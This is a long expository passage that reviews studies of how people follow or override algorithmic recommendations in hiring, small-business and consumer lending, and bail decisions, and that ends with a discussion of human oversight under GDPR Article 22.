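One group read basic instructions. Another also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all relevant information. A third read instead that EU data protection law made them responsible for the decision, and that they had to verify the ratings and explain their choices afterwards.

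People who read the warning about errors checked more and thought they had made better decisions, but people who read about their responsibility did not check more. Similarly, in Skitka's flight simulator experiment, explaining errors helped, but ordering people to verify did not reliably help. A warning about errors gives people a reason to check, whereas knowing they would be at fault for a mistake doesn't help them judge how likely one is.

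It is less certain that the warning led to better choices. Participants who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, but careful people may do both regardless of what they read. In its summary of findings, *Check the box!* reports that the warning increased checking and raised participants' ratings of their own decisions, but doesn't mention better choices. Participants may simply have felt better about their decisions because they had worked harder on them.

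The résumé experiment included something closer to bias training, an implicit association test. Participants quickly sorted words and pictures related to race and social status, and their reaction times indicate how closely they associate race with status. Half the groups took the test before choosing candidates and half afterwards. Those who took it first made less stereotypical choices, favouring Black and Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs about 13% more and Asian candidates for low-status jobs about 13% less.

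HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reported this as a 13% drop in bias, which overstates the evidence. The order of the tasks appeared to affect choices differently for high-status and low-status jobs, but no comparison between particular groups was statistically significant. Wilson and colleagues also report no significant sign that taking the test first changed how closely people followed the advice. The test may have made participants think about stereotypes in general without making them more resistant to a biased tool. Participants' test scores did not help predict their choices either.

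### Which applicants lose

A recruiter's reliance on a tool harms applicants when the tool gets a checkable fact wrong, as with the unrecognised degree, and she doesn't open the file. She can correct such errors by checking each applicant's file. Her reliance also harms applicants when the tool favours one group among people of similar merit. Each of those choices looks defensible on its own, so somebody has to compare the tool's recommendations across many similar applicants to find the bias.

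Overriding the tool does more harm when it predicts better than the recruiter and she is relying only on a general impression. Those harmed include applicants the tool rated green whom a manager passes over for a yellow-rated one she liked, and women whom recruiters scored lower than the AI did. They are unlikely to find out, and their rejections would count as successes under a policy that treats every override as a safeguard for applicants.

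Employers have much more reason to notice bad overrides than biased tie-breaks. Workers who leave early cost money, and a firm can compare how long different managers' hires stay, as Hoffman and colleagues did. But if a tool always picks the White candidate when two are equally good, the firm hires someone just as capable and its performance records show no loss. The applicant who loses out may also be rejected by other employers that use the same tool.

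A hiring test that accurately predicts how long people will stay in a job may still favour one group among applicants who would stay equally long. If the employer forbids overrides of the test because they have been poor, it will probably hire people who stay longer, but the test will then decide every close choice in that group's favour.

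## Private information and disagreement in lending

Hiring managers who often overrode a test tended to hire people who left sooner, even though they had met the applicants and could have learned things the test missed. Loan officers who lend to small businesses may have more useful information than those managers did. A restaurant owner often has no audited accounts, so an officer might count the tables served at lunchtime and multiply by the average price of a meal. Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, use this example of soft information, which is hard to verify for anyone except the person who collected it. Soft information is private if the officer has it and the model does not use it.

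Private information is the best reason for letting people override a model, because a loan officer who has facts the model lacks can be right where even an excellent model is wrong. Without extra facts, the officer can improve on the model only by combining the same information better, and people are usually worse at that than statistical models.

Suppose a bank refuses applicants whose risk of default is above 10%, and its model puts a shopkeeper at 12% because his debts have risen sharply. The loan officer learns that he borrowed to renovate his house and that the work is finished. If this halves his odds of default, his risk is about 6% and she should approve the loan. But the bank would record the same override if she approved it because he comes from her home town, because she always trusts her instincts over the model, or because she is two loans short of her target.

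### A lender that brought its loan officers back

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China. Loan officers made its lending decisions from 2016 to 2020, and a model made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought officers back. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so it could no longer charge risky borrowers as much as the model suggested, and it wanted to reach customers for whom soft information probably matters more.

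The model uses over 20,000 variables to recommend approval or rejection, along with a credit limit, interest rate and term. The company randomly assigns each application to an officer, who talks to the applicant online for about 30 minutes and then decides. The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The model suggested terms even for applicants it recommended rejecting, so the table includes them.

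| Average per loan | Model's recommendation | Officers' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Estimated profit | 12,109 yuan | 13,153 yuan |

The model had recommended rejecting 61% of these borrowers, or about 11,000. The share of the model's rejections that officers overrode is unknown, because the sample contains only approved loans and Chinese privacy law prevents the company from keeping refused applications. If officers agreed with another 11,000 rejections, they overrode half of the total, but if they agreed with another 99,000, they overrode only a tenth. Chen and colleagues argue that the missing applications don't affect their comparison, because the company told them that officers rarely refuse anyone the model approves. Even so, those applications could include many good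 borrowers whom both the model and the officer refused.

The officers' decisions raised estimated profit by about 1,000 yuan per loan on average, but lowered it on about 43% of loans. The researchers could not observe what the company would have earned by following the model, so they assumed that a borrower offered half as much credit would borrow half as much and be equally likely to default. Where the model had recommended rejection, they assumed the company would have lent the money to others at the previous month's average rate.

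Under these assumptions, an officer can raise profit by lending more, and loan size explains most of the difference in profit per loan. Average profit divided by the average credit limit was 8.1% for the officers and 9.5% for the model, so the officers earned less on each yuan of credit they approved. They may still have made the company more money if it had spare funds to lend, but their higher profit per loan is weak evidence that they were better at choosing borrowers.

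Comparing loans shows more clearly when officers helped. The researchers used officers' written comments to identify soft information, and other records to identify circumstances that might distort the officers' decisions. The table shows how much more or less officers added to profit in each case, as a percentage of the amount borrowed. Some entries are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Circumstance | Difference in what officers added |
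|---|---|
| Comment mentions support from the borrower's family | +0.46 points |
| Comment explains a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +0.44 points |
| Comment discusses the prospects of the business | +0.22 points |
| Approval during the busiest hours of the day | −0.23 points |
| Officer lagging behind on the number of approvals | −0.70 points |
| Officer and borrower from the same province | −1.00 points |
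| Borrower also has loans from other lenders | −1.47 points |

Officers did better when they recorded soft information, as expected if the information was useful. But these differences were small, and most disappeared when the researchers assumed that a borrower would draw the same amount whatever the limit, up to the model's maximum.

Officers added less when a borrower came from their own province, which suggests favouritism, since the shared origin could have helped them understand the borrower. The result for borrowers with other loans is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues treat it as a sign of algorithm aversion, because the model is better at complicated cases and the officers' screen flags them. But officers who trusted the model might also have found these cases difficult.

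In July 2024, the company began to assess officers on their default rate as well as the number of loans they approved. Comments about family support and business prospects were then associated with larger gains, and shared origins did less damage. Pressure to catch up with colleagues did more damage, as did the circumstances that the researchers link to algorithm aversion. At about the same time, the company also separated the loan department from the department that finds customers, so the new assessment may not explain all of these changes.

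The borrowers in the study got larger, cheaper and longer loans than the model recommended, and most would have got no loan from this company if it had followed the model. Whether they were better off depends on what happened to those who struggled to repay. The company's collectors may contact a borrower's relatives and business associates to shame him into paying, and China does not allow personal bankruptcy. The company usually recovers at least the principal. A loan can therefore be disastrous for the borrower and still count as a success when judged by the lender's profit.

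### More discretion for some lenders

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested discretion in a randomised experiment with 428 lenders. The lenders were suppliers that offered trade credit, which lets business customers pay later for goods. They subscribed to Credit2B, whose model scores customers and recommends a credit limit for each. Costello served on Credit2B's advisory board.

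From 30 November 2018, a random half of the lenders could move a slider to raise or lower the recommended limit, and Credit2B told them to use it to reflect their expertise and private information. Lenders in the control group saw only the model's recommendation, but many could already depart from it to some extent, so the experiment compares more discretion with less. The gap between actual credit and the recommended limit grew by 18 percentage points more among lenders with the slider than in the control group. Lenders with the slider did not lend significantly more in total, but they made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases.

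Over the next two months, late payment fell 13% more among customers of lenders with the slider. The improvement came mainly from privately owned customers with no account on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. For listed companies, and for private ones with social media accounts, extra discretion made no detectable difference. This pattern is what one would expect if lenders were using private information, which would help most where the model had the least data. The researchers had not registered these comparisons in advance, but based them on earlier theories of lending.

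Discretion led to worse payment among customers that had many suppliers to choose from. Orders also grew by 68% more for lenders with the slider than for the control group, so these lenders may have accepted some late payment to win sales. If so, their overrides served a different goal from the one the model was built for, which was to predict whether customers would pay on time. The order figures cover each lender as a whole, so they can't show whether the riskier customers placed the extra orders or whether those orders were worth the risk.

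Customers whose limits rose presumably benefited, but with total lending unchanged, others had to receive less. The researchers could not observe refusals directly, but when they treated missing transactions as refusals, the lenders' adjustments looked slightly larger. That check can't show whether a refused customer would have paid, so if a lender wrongly cut off a small firm, the mistake would not appear as a late payment.

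### Catching errors and raising prices

People can sometimes improve on a model even when they have no private information. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Tian Lu of Arizona State University discusses his field experiment on loan officers, *The Power of Disagreement*. The article says that officers made better decisions when encouraged to question an algorithm, but the experiment varied whether they could see the main factors behind its recommendations. Seeing the factors made officers' overrides more selective, though not much more frequent, because officers could spot cases in which the factors seemed to contradict one another. A recommendation to reject someone might, for example, cite both a stable income and a high risk of losing it.

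In the laboratory experiments described earlier, explanations often made people follow wrong advice as well as right advice. Lu's officers may have done better because they could check for a contradiction without knowing whether the borrower would repay. He reports that they rejected fewer creditworthy applicants and did not approve significantly more who later defaulted, so borrowers gained as well as the lender. Too much disagreement made decisions worse, as happens whenever more than half of a reviewer's overrides are wrong. The size of the benefit is unclear because Lu gives no figures in the interview and doesn't explain how he established which rejected applicants would have repaid.

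Human review had a different effect at LendingClub, an American online lender. According to *Second Opinions* (2026), the company randomly selects some borrowers for verification, which allows a person to review the algorithm's decision. Reviewed borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates than others with identical recorded credit profiles. The reviewers' rate increases also helped predict who would default, even after accounting for the AI's own prediction.

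A higher rate can cause a default by making the loan harder to repay. *Second Opinions* rules this out as the main explanation and attributes the result to better screening. The reviewers seem to have interpreted the same information differently from the algorithm. They may also have raised rates out of caution, because they were unsure about the algorithm's recommendations or because of their own incentives.

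Better screening cannot easily justify the higher average rate. Because selection was random, reviewed borrowers should have been no riskier as a group than similar borrowers who were not reviewed. Reviewers could have charged the riskier ones more and the safer ones less, leaving the average unchanged. Unless the algorithm had set rates too low for everyone, some people paid more because they were selected. If review raised the rate on a three-year loan of $10,000 from 12% to 15%, the borrower would pay about $520 more in total.

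The default figures may also leave out people who refused the higher rate. Borrowers with good alternatives are the most likely to refuse, so those who accept may be riskier. This could make a reviewer's rate increases look more accurate than they were.

### Showing officers a rougher score

Lenders can also change how officers respond to a model by changing how much of its prediction they see. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) propose replacing a detailed score with a few broad categories separated by carefully chosen thresholds. In the simplest version, the officer sees only whether an applicant scored above or below a single threshold.

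Giving people less information can help when they weigh it badly. Suppose a loan should go ahead if the chance of repayment is above 50%. A model puts an applicant at 60%, but an officer who gives the model too little weight settles on 45% and refuses. If she sees only that the model's estimate is above 50%, she has to rely on the average chance of repayment for everyone in that group, which might be 80%. That could raise her own estimate to 55%, so she approves. She can still refuse if she has strong evidence against the applicant.

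Dreyfuss and Hoong show mathematically that the best single threshold is usually close to the point at which someone who knew only the model's score would switch from refusing to approving. Like the cut-off for releasing defendants, this point depends on how serious the two mistakes are relative to each other. If a bad loan loses as much as a good one earns, the point is a 50% chance of repayment. Their result assumes that small changes in the threshold would not greatly change who follows the advice, and that those who follow it have fairly typical information about the applicant. An officer who weighs all the evidence correctly does best with the full score.

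They tested the idea on 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each made 60 hypothetical decisions about real applications to the lender Home Credit and earned 10 cents for each correct one. They randomly varied whether the specialists saw no score, the full score, or only whether the score was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%. The 50% threshold worked best, as the theory predicted. Specialists were 4 percentage points more accurate with it than with the full score, and 6 points more accurate than with no score. They also decided about 7% faster than with the full score.

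In this experiment, the specialists had no useful private information. Given the model's score, a specialist's own view of the application did not help predict repayment. The rougher score therefore helped people rely more on the model, and the experiment doesn't show that it would help them use their own knowledge. The 4-point gain closed 40% of the gap between the specialists' accuracy and the best achievable, so simply following the model would have raised accuracy by about another 6 points.

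Coarsening the score could lead an officer with private information to make worse decisions. Suppose she discovers something that triples an applicant's odds of default. If the model put his chance of repayment at 95%, it falls to about 86% and she should still approve. If the model put it at 55%, it falls to about 29% and she should refuse. When she sees only "above 50%", she can't tell these cases apart. Dreyfuss and Hoong also cite a fact-checking experiment in which coarsening did not improve on the full score, so the benefit varies with the task or the people doing it.

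The experiment used past loans, so it didn't affect any borrowers. Home Credit had approved all of the loans, which is how the researchers knew who had repaid. The results might differ for the kinds of applicants the company had refused.

### The effect of expecting a score

A score can affect decisions before anyone sees it. Paravisini and Schoar ran a four-month trial at eight branches of BancaMia, a Colombian bank that lends to very small businesses. A committee at each branch, including the loan officer and the branch manager, reviewed applications. If its members couldn't agree, they sent the case to a regional manager or told the officer to collect more information, both of which took up the bank's time.

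The researchers randomly divided applications into three groups as each discussion began. In one group, the committee decided without a score. In another, it saw the score first. In the third, it made a provisional decision, knowing that it would see the score immediately afterwards.

Without a score, committees reached a decision on 89% of applications. Scores raised this by 4.6 percentage points, which cut unresolved cases by about 42%. In the group that made provisional decisions, three-quarters of the improvement came before committees saw the score, and they almost never changed their minds afterwards.

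The weight on advice in this group would have been close to zero, yet the tool had already changed what the committees did. Committee members may have worked harder because the score would show whether their judgement was reasonable, or felt safer deciding because a score could later justify their decisions. Paravisini and Schoar could not identify the exact reason, but they could rule out new information as the cause of the earlier decisions because the committees had not yet seen the score.

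Branches with scores had fewer defaults and more profitable loans than similar branches without them. They did not approve more loans or lend larger amounts on average, so the trial provides no evidence that borrowers as a group received more credit, though some probably got an answer sooner. Before applications reached a committee, loan officers had already turned some people away in the field or advised them to ask for less. Committees rejected only 0.3% of the control applications on which they reached a decision, but that figure excludes people turned away earlier. The bank discarded its information about anyone who never reached a committee.

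BancaMia also put soft information into its model by including officers' ratings of how well organised a business was and how well its owner understood it. Because the score already reflects these impressions, they no longer give officers a reason to override it.

### Small businesses and consumer credit

The Chinese and Colombian lenders both had staff who spoke to borrowers, and the trade-credit suppliers dealt directly with their customers. In consumer credit, by contrast, Dreyfuss and Hoong report that algorithms assess many credit card and car loan applications with minimal human oversight, though people still make the final decision on mortgages. They also cite a US survey in which about 31% of banks used financial technology in at least one step of small-business lending, mainly to help staff rather than replace them.

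The case for human overrides is weaker where staff see only the data the model has already used. Chen and colleagues cite research by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) in which automated underwriting of car loans outperformed human underwriters. The human underwriters struggled more with complex cases and had an incentive to set prices too low to win business. LendingClub's reviewers added something to the algorithm's predictions, but borrowers paid more on average for the review.

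Consumers can have relevant private information too. If a card issuer's model rejects someone because his debts have risen, he may have as good an explanation as the shopkeeper who renovated his house. An override could help him only if the issuer let him explain and had someone check what he said.

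## Selective overriding and blame in bail

Judges who set bail can also have information that their tool lacks, and they often override it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that judges in a large mid-Atlantic city overrode 54% of the tool's recommendations to detain and 12% of its recommendations to release. The recommendations still influenced their decisions. The share of defendants released fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changes from release to detention.

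The study covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. For each case, the judge received a report with two six-point scores, one for failure to appear in court and one for a new arrest. The tool recommended detention only in the 16% of cases with the highest score for a new arrest. The report also contained facts the tool didn't use, such as the defendant's address and a detailed description of the charges.

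A pretrial officer could recommend overriding the tool if a supervisor approved. Officers did this in about 8% of cases, nearly always to recommend detention. In one sample report, the tool recommended releasing a homeless defendant charged with endangering children, with regular check-ins. The officer recommended something harsher, citing a threat to the victim or others, signs of mental illness and an earlier release on similar charges. A judge who reads such a report has to go against either the tool or the officer.

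Officers may prefer harsher recommendations because people are more likely to blame them for a bad release than for a needless detention. But they also learn about threats and other warning signs that the tool doesn't count, so making its recommendations harsher doesn't show that they were protecting themselves.

### Judging overrides when outcomes are missing

A judge may override a tool because she wants to release more or fewer people than its designer did, which is a difference in values rather than a mistake about who is risky. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at her own release rate. If she released 80 of every 100 defendants, they compared those 80 with the 80 the tool rated least risky. She did better than the tool if a smaller share of the people she released missed court or had a new arrest, outcomes the researchers call misconduct.

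The tool's 80 include people the judge detained, so how they would have behaved on release is unknown, which is the selective labels problem. The researchers estimated this by comparing judges, who see similar people because defendants come before whichever judge is on duty. Suppose one judge releases 80% of low-scoring defendants and 12% of those released get into trouble. A second releases 90%, with 13% getting into trouble, and a third releases 95%, with 13.5%. A line through these points reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%, which is the estimate for all low-scoring defendants. The researchers repeated this for a range of cut-off scores.

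Judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points compared with following the tool at the same release rates. After allowing for chance, the researchers estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. An estimated 69% would have done better by releasing the same number of people at random.

That last result comes from comparing strict and lenient judges. If strict judges were detaining the riskiest people, the defendants they released should have behaved better than those released by lenient judges, but they did not. Extending the trend across judges to a release rate of 100% gives a misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants, compared with 15.9% for those whom judges released. Judges released 83% of defendants, so these rates imply that only about 9% of the people they detained would have committed misconduct.

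This estimate is sensitive to small errors. The 14.7% has a standard error of one percentage point, so the true figure could easily be 15.7%, which would mean that about 15% of detained people would have got into trouble, much the same as those released. The comparison with the tool is more robust. When the researchers extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and then allowed for the best and worst possible outcomes among the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the tool. This result depends on cases reaching judges more or less at random. If the analysis didn't use that fact, the data would be compatible with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse.

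Judges might also have had other goals, such as preventing violence even if more defendants missed court dates. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society. Under local law, judges are supposed to consider only the risk of misconduct. A judge who is also more lenient towards defendants with young children might be acting humanely, but she would score badly on this measure.

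### What the better judges did differently

The researchers divided the judges into those who probably did worse than the tool and those who had a better chance of beating it. Both groups overrode the tool about equally often and at similar scores, so a court could not identify its better judges by counting overrides. Experience, political party and legal training did not help either, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. Judges' results in the first half of their cases helped predict those in the second half, so the differences were not just luck.

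The better and worse judges used the tool's own inputs in nearly the same way, but differed in how they used other information. The worse judges were much less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They gave less weight to the warnings that officers added to the report, although these warnings were better predictors. In a survey, they gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges emphasised mental health, drug use and ability to pay.

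Some overrides had nothing to do with the defendant. In the study, after judges heard the case of someone arrested for a killing or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the worse judges' release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed. Usually, a different judge had released the person accused of the violent crime. Hearing such a case may have made violence seem more likely than it was, or reminded judges how much blame a bad release can bring.

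About a third of judges overrode the tool in ways that reduced racial disparities. Under these judges, the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to get into trouble was smaller than under the tool. Judges who were more accurate than the tool were more likely to be in this group.

The conditions the better judges set may explain part of their advantage. They were 13 percentage points more likely than the worse judges to order supervision and 9 points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment or similar measures, while the worse judges set money bail more often. If supervision or treatment prevents misconduct, a judge can outperform the tool without being better at predicting who is risky.

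Angelova and colleagues estimate that following the tool at existing release rates would prevent about 300 cases of misconduct a year. Compared with the tool, the better group of judges reduced misconduct by 1.5 percentage points, while the worse group increased it by 3.5. Requiring all judges to follow the tool would therefore lower misconduct by 2.4 points, and requiring only the worse group to do so would lower it by about 2.7. Exempting the better group would thus reduce misconduct by only about 0.3 points more, and the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify that group reliably.

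The researchers estimate that releasing everyone would free about 1,950 more people a year and lower the misconduct rate among released defendants. But total misconduct would still rise, from about 13 to 15 cases per 100 defendants, because more people would be free.

### The Dane County trial

All the judges in the mid-Atlantic city saw the tool's output, so their records can't show whether it improved their decisions. Dane County's trial can address that question, because the court official deciding bail received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) only in even-numbered cases. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* that the software blocked staff from printing it in the other cases. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019.

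One official, Commissioner Jason Hanson, heard the great majority of these cases. The trial can therefore show fairly precisely how the printout affected his decisions, but it provides little evidence of how much the effect would vary between judges, and adding thousands more of his cases would not provide more.

Hanson told Greiner and colleagues that the PSA was the best tool he had and that it improved his decisions. When they asked how he would react if it turned out to have no effect on missed court dates, new arrests or time in jail, he replied, "I'd be astonished." In an interim analysis of 2,262 arrests with a year of follow-up, they found no statistically significant effect on any of those outcomes or on several measures of racial fairness. They warned that they did not yet have enough data to draw firm conclusions.

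The printout affected Hanson's bail orders. He was somewhat less likely to require cash when it showed a low risk and somewhat more likely when it showed a high one, and his orders varied less from case to case. He looked first at the score for failure to appear and the record of missed court dates, then at whether the defendant had another case pending. He paid less attention to the recommendation because he suspected it came from a hurried debate about community standards rather than from evidence. Much of the printout's value to him probably came from its summary of the defendant's criminal history.

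Dane County ended randomization of the PSA more than seven months before the interim results were reported. In a December 2019 memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that staff would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020.

### Judge alone, judge with PSA and PSA alone

Imai used the interim data to compare the judge alone, the judge with the PSA and the PSA alone. The analysis covers only the 1,891 first arrests, because a commissioner who had seen someone's printout in an earlier case might remember it. The two errors are again needless cash bail and a signature bond followed by a new arrest.

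Seeing the PSA made the judge 5.6 percentage points more likely to agree with its recommendation, but did not significantly change how often he made either error. Hanson thought he had become better at guessing the scores in cases without a printout. If he was right, the trial would understate the effect of introducing the PSA to someone who had never used it.

To assess the PSA alone, Imai had to work out what would have happened if the court had followed every recommendation. Suppose that in 1,000 cases the judge gives signature bonds to 200 people for whom the PSA recommends cash bail. Of these, 130 have no new arrest and 70 do. Following the PSA would add 130 needless cash bail orders and avoid 70 bad releases. Suppose the judge also requires cash bail from 100 people for whom the PSA recommends a signature bond. Nobody knows which of them would have been arrested again if given a signature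 bond, so Imai's method considers every possibility.

| How those 100 people would have behaved | Change in needless cash bail | Change in bad releases | Change in total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None would have had a new arrest | +30 | −70 | −40 |
| All would have had a new arrest | +130 | +30 | +160 |

In this example, the PSA alone certainly causes more needless cash bail, but it could make more or fewer errors in total. In the real results, the PSA alone also produced substantially more needless cash bail than the judge did, while the difference in bad releases was generally not significant. The PSA made significantly more total errors than the judge for non-white defendants, but not for defendants overall. The paper's claim that PSA decisions are "less accurate" than the judge's therefore needs qualifying.

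Whether the judge does better than the PSA alone also depends on how much harm each error does. The data clearly favour the judge only if a needless cash bail order is at least 1.78 times as harmful as a release followed by an arrest. For officials who think such a release is worse, the comparison is inconclusive. The data do not clearly favour the PSA at any weighting.

Imai also gave Llama 3, an older open-source language model, the facts that the PSA uses and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Its choices too would have led to substantially more needless cash bail than the judge's decisions.

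The trial may not fully meet the method's condition that the printout affect defendants only through the judge's decision. Hanson could refer people for supervision without specifying how strict it should be. Greiner and colleagues report that pretrial staff then used the level recommended by the PSA system if the case had a printout, and otherwise chose a level themselves. If this changed how closely people were supervised, and so how many arrests were prevented or offences detected, the comparison would mix the effect of supervision with the printout's effect on Hanson's decisions.

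These results come from about 40% of the trial's cases, and Imai presents them as an illustration of the method. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, January 2024) summarises the trial's final report, but Imai's three-way comparison, published in 2025, still uses the interim data.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The tool in the mid-Atlantic city outperformed most judges, but the one in Dane County produced more needless cash bail than the judge did and may have been less accurate overall. Differences in the tools' thresholds could explain much of this apparent conflict.

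Angelova and colleagues adjusted the tool's threshold to match each judge's release rate, so their comparison tests only whether the tool or the judge is better at ranking defendants by risk. Imai and colleagues used the PSA's recommendations unadjusted, and these were harsher than the judge's decisions. Their figures imply that, in cases where the judge received no PSA printout, the PSA recommended cash bail about 36% of the time and the judge required it about 25% of the time.

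The invented figures below show how one tool could win the first comparison and lose the second. They cover 1,000 defendants, of whom 250 would be arrested again if released on a signature bond.

| | Cash bail orders | Needless cash bail | Bad releases | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 250 | 160 | 160 | 320 |
| Tool at the judge's release rate | 250 | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Tool at its own threshold | 360 | 230 | 120 | 350 |

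The tool ranks people better than the judge, but it makes more errors in total because its threshold is strict. An official who thinks a bad release is twice as harmful as needless cash bail would still prefer the tool at this threshold to the judge, because it avoids 40 bad releases while adding 70 needless orders. Using the tool at the judge's release rate would do less harm than either. Nobody has shown that this explains the Dane County result, since Imai did not compare the PSA with the judge at the same release rate.

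The settings also differed in ways that could have helped Dane County's judge.

| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| People deciding | 62 judges | Mostly one commissioner |
| Tool | Built and tested on local defendants | Built for use anywhere in the United States |
| Information from lawyers | Very little, and judges usually decide before the hearing | Prosecutor and defence lawyer both speak at the hearing |
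| Decision studied | Release or detention | Signature bond or cash bail |
| Main outcome | Missed court date or new arrest | New arrest |

Hanson heard from a prosecutor and from a defence lawyer whose office had usually tried to interview the defendant that morning, so he probably had more useful private information than the city's judges. He may also be good at the job, like the 10% of the city's judges who beat the tool.

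Under Wisconsin law, cash bail may be only as high as needed to make sure the defendant appears in court, and commissioners focused mainly on the next court date. Imai's main results instead measured Hanson's decisions by new arrests, which should have counted against him. The PSA alone also led to more needless cash bail than Hanson's decisions when Imai used other outcomes, so the choice of new arrests doesn't explain why he did better on that measure.

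The studies also address different questions. Angelova and colleagues show that most of the city's judges would have done better to override the tool less, but they can't show whether those judges would have done worse without it. Imai found that giving the judge the tool made no detectable difference to his accuracy. Both findings could hold in the same court if judges mostly went on deciding as they had before they were given the tool.

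### Deference, selective adherence and blame avoidance

A judge may follow a tool because she trusts it or doesn't check it (deference), because it supports the decision she already favours (selective adherence), or because departing from it would be hard to defend (blame avoidance). Each explanation predicts different behaviour.

| Explanation | Effect of showing the judge a recommendation | Effect of more public scrutiny |
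|---|---|---|
| Deference | She moves towards it even when she had favoured something else | Little change, unless scrutiny makes her check more |
| Selective adherence | She keeps her original decision but cites the tool when it agrees | Little change |
| Blame avoidance | She moves towards it most when it affects how much blame she would face | She follows recommendations to detain more often |

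When the judge in the Dane County trial decided without seeing the PSA's recommendations, he disagreed with about 30% of them. Seeing them reduced disagreements by less than a fifth, so he must have kept to his own view in most of the cases where it differed from the tool's, rather than deferring blindly.

Judges in the mid-Atlantic city accepted most recommendations to release and rejected more than half of those to detain. This pattern could reflect selective adherence, but a judge who is more lenient than the tool will produce it without reacting to the tool at all. Dane County's figures show almost the same pattern in cases where the judge never saw the recommendation. He gave signature bonds to about 57% of the people for whom the PSA would have recommended cash bail, and required cash from about 15% of those for whom it would have recommended a signature bond. To detect selective adherence,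 researchers need to know what the judge would have decided without the recommendation.

Judges' statements in court don't settle the matter either. Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes a Dane County hearing for a man with three pending cases and a missed court date who was accused of attacking his fiancé. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash bail. Asmus, the official deciding the case, called it "a close call" and said he would order a signature bond and "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". He may have trusted the tool to settle a case he found difficult, used it to support a decision he already preferred, or wanted to share responsibility if the man went on to attack her.

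Court procedure also encouraged such remarks. During the trial, Hanson usually mentioned the PSA when he announced a decision in a case with a printout. If nobody had mentioned it by the end of the hearing, a staff member often brought it up. A judge could therefore cite a score that had not affected the decision.

Elections provide a better test of blame avoidance, because neither the defendant's risk nor the tool's accuracy depends on when elections are held. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards.

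McLaughlin and Spiess's model predicts this. In the earlier example, an extra penalty of 2 for a bad release against the tool's advice lowered the judge's cut-off for release from 25% to about 17%. If an election doubles that penalty to 4, the cut-off falls to 1/(1 + 3 + 4), or 12.5%, although her view of the defendant hasn't changed.

Judges may also become stricter with risky defendants before an election whether or not a tool recommends detention. Comparing defendants just above and just below the tool's threshold would help separate the two explanations. If the recommendation matters, the gap in their release rates should widen as the election approaches. In Kentucky, a recommendation to release made judges more lenient, which fits the idea that judges favour whichever decision a recommendation makes easier to defend.

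Angelova and colleagues found little change in misconduct around elections and concluded that this kind of scrutiny doesn't make judges use algorithms more effectively. But a modest improvement would have been hard to detect. If judges reduced the share of high-risk defendants they released from 54% to 44%, misconduct among released defendants would fall by only about 0.3 percentage points, based on figures from the researchers' earlier study. Those figures also imply that about 70% of the high-risk defendants whom judges released had no recorded misconduct, so many of those detained because an election was near would probably not have committed misconduct if released.

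## Human oversight as a legal safeguard

Legislators and regulators often allow automated tools only if a person can review, change or stop the result, an arrangement lawyers call human oversight. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, identify three reasons for it in the legal literature: a person can correct the tool's errors and biases, can answer for the outcome, which software cannot, and can respond with empathy. Their example of empathy is a teacher who learns that a failing student has been caring for siblings.

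In hiring, lending and bail, the safeguard is mainly supposed to work by correcting errors. That argument has four premises:

1. The reviewer can tell when the tool is wrong.
2. She has the time and authority to change its verdict.
3. She is willing to do so.
4. Her changes make the decisions better.

### What the rules require

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A company can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

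Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, which gives companies a reason to add a human reviewer. EU data protection authorities have warned that a token reviewer doesn't count. Under their guidance, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The SCHUFA ruling closed another gap by treating a credit score as the decision itself if the lender draws strongly on it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that companies could use the exception for decisions necessary for a contract even where a person could have made the decision.

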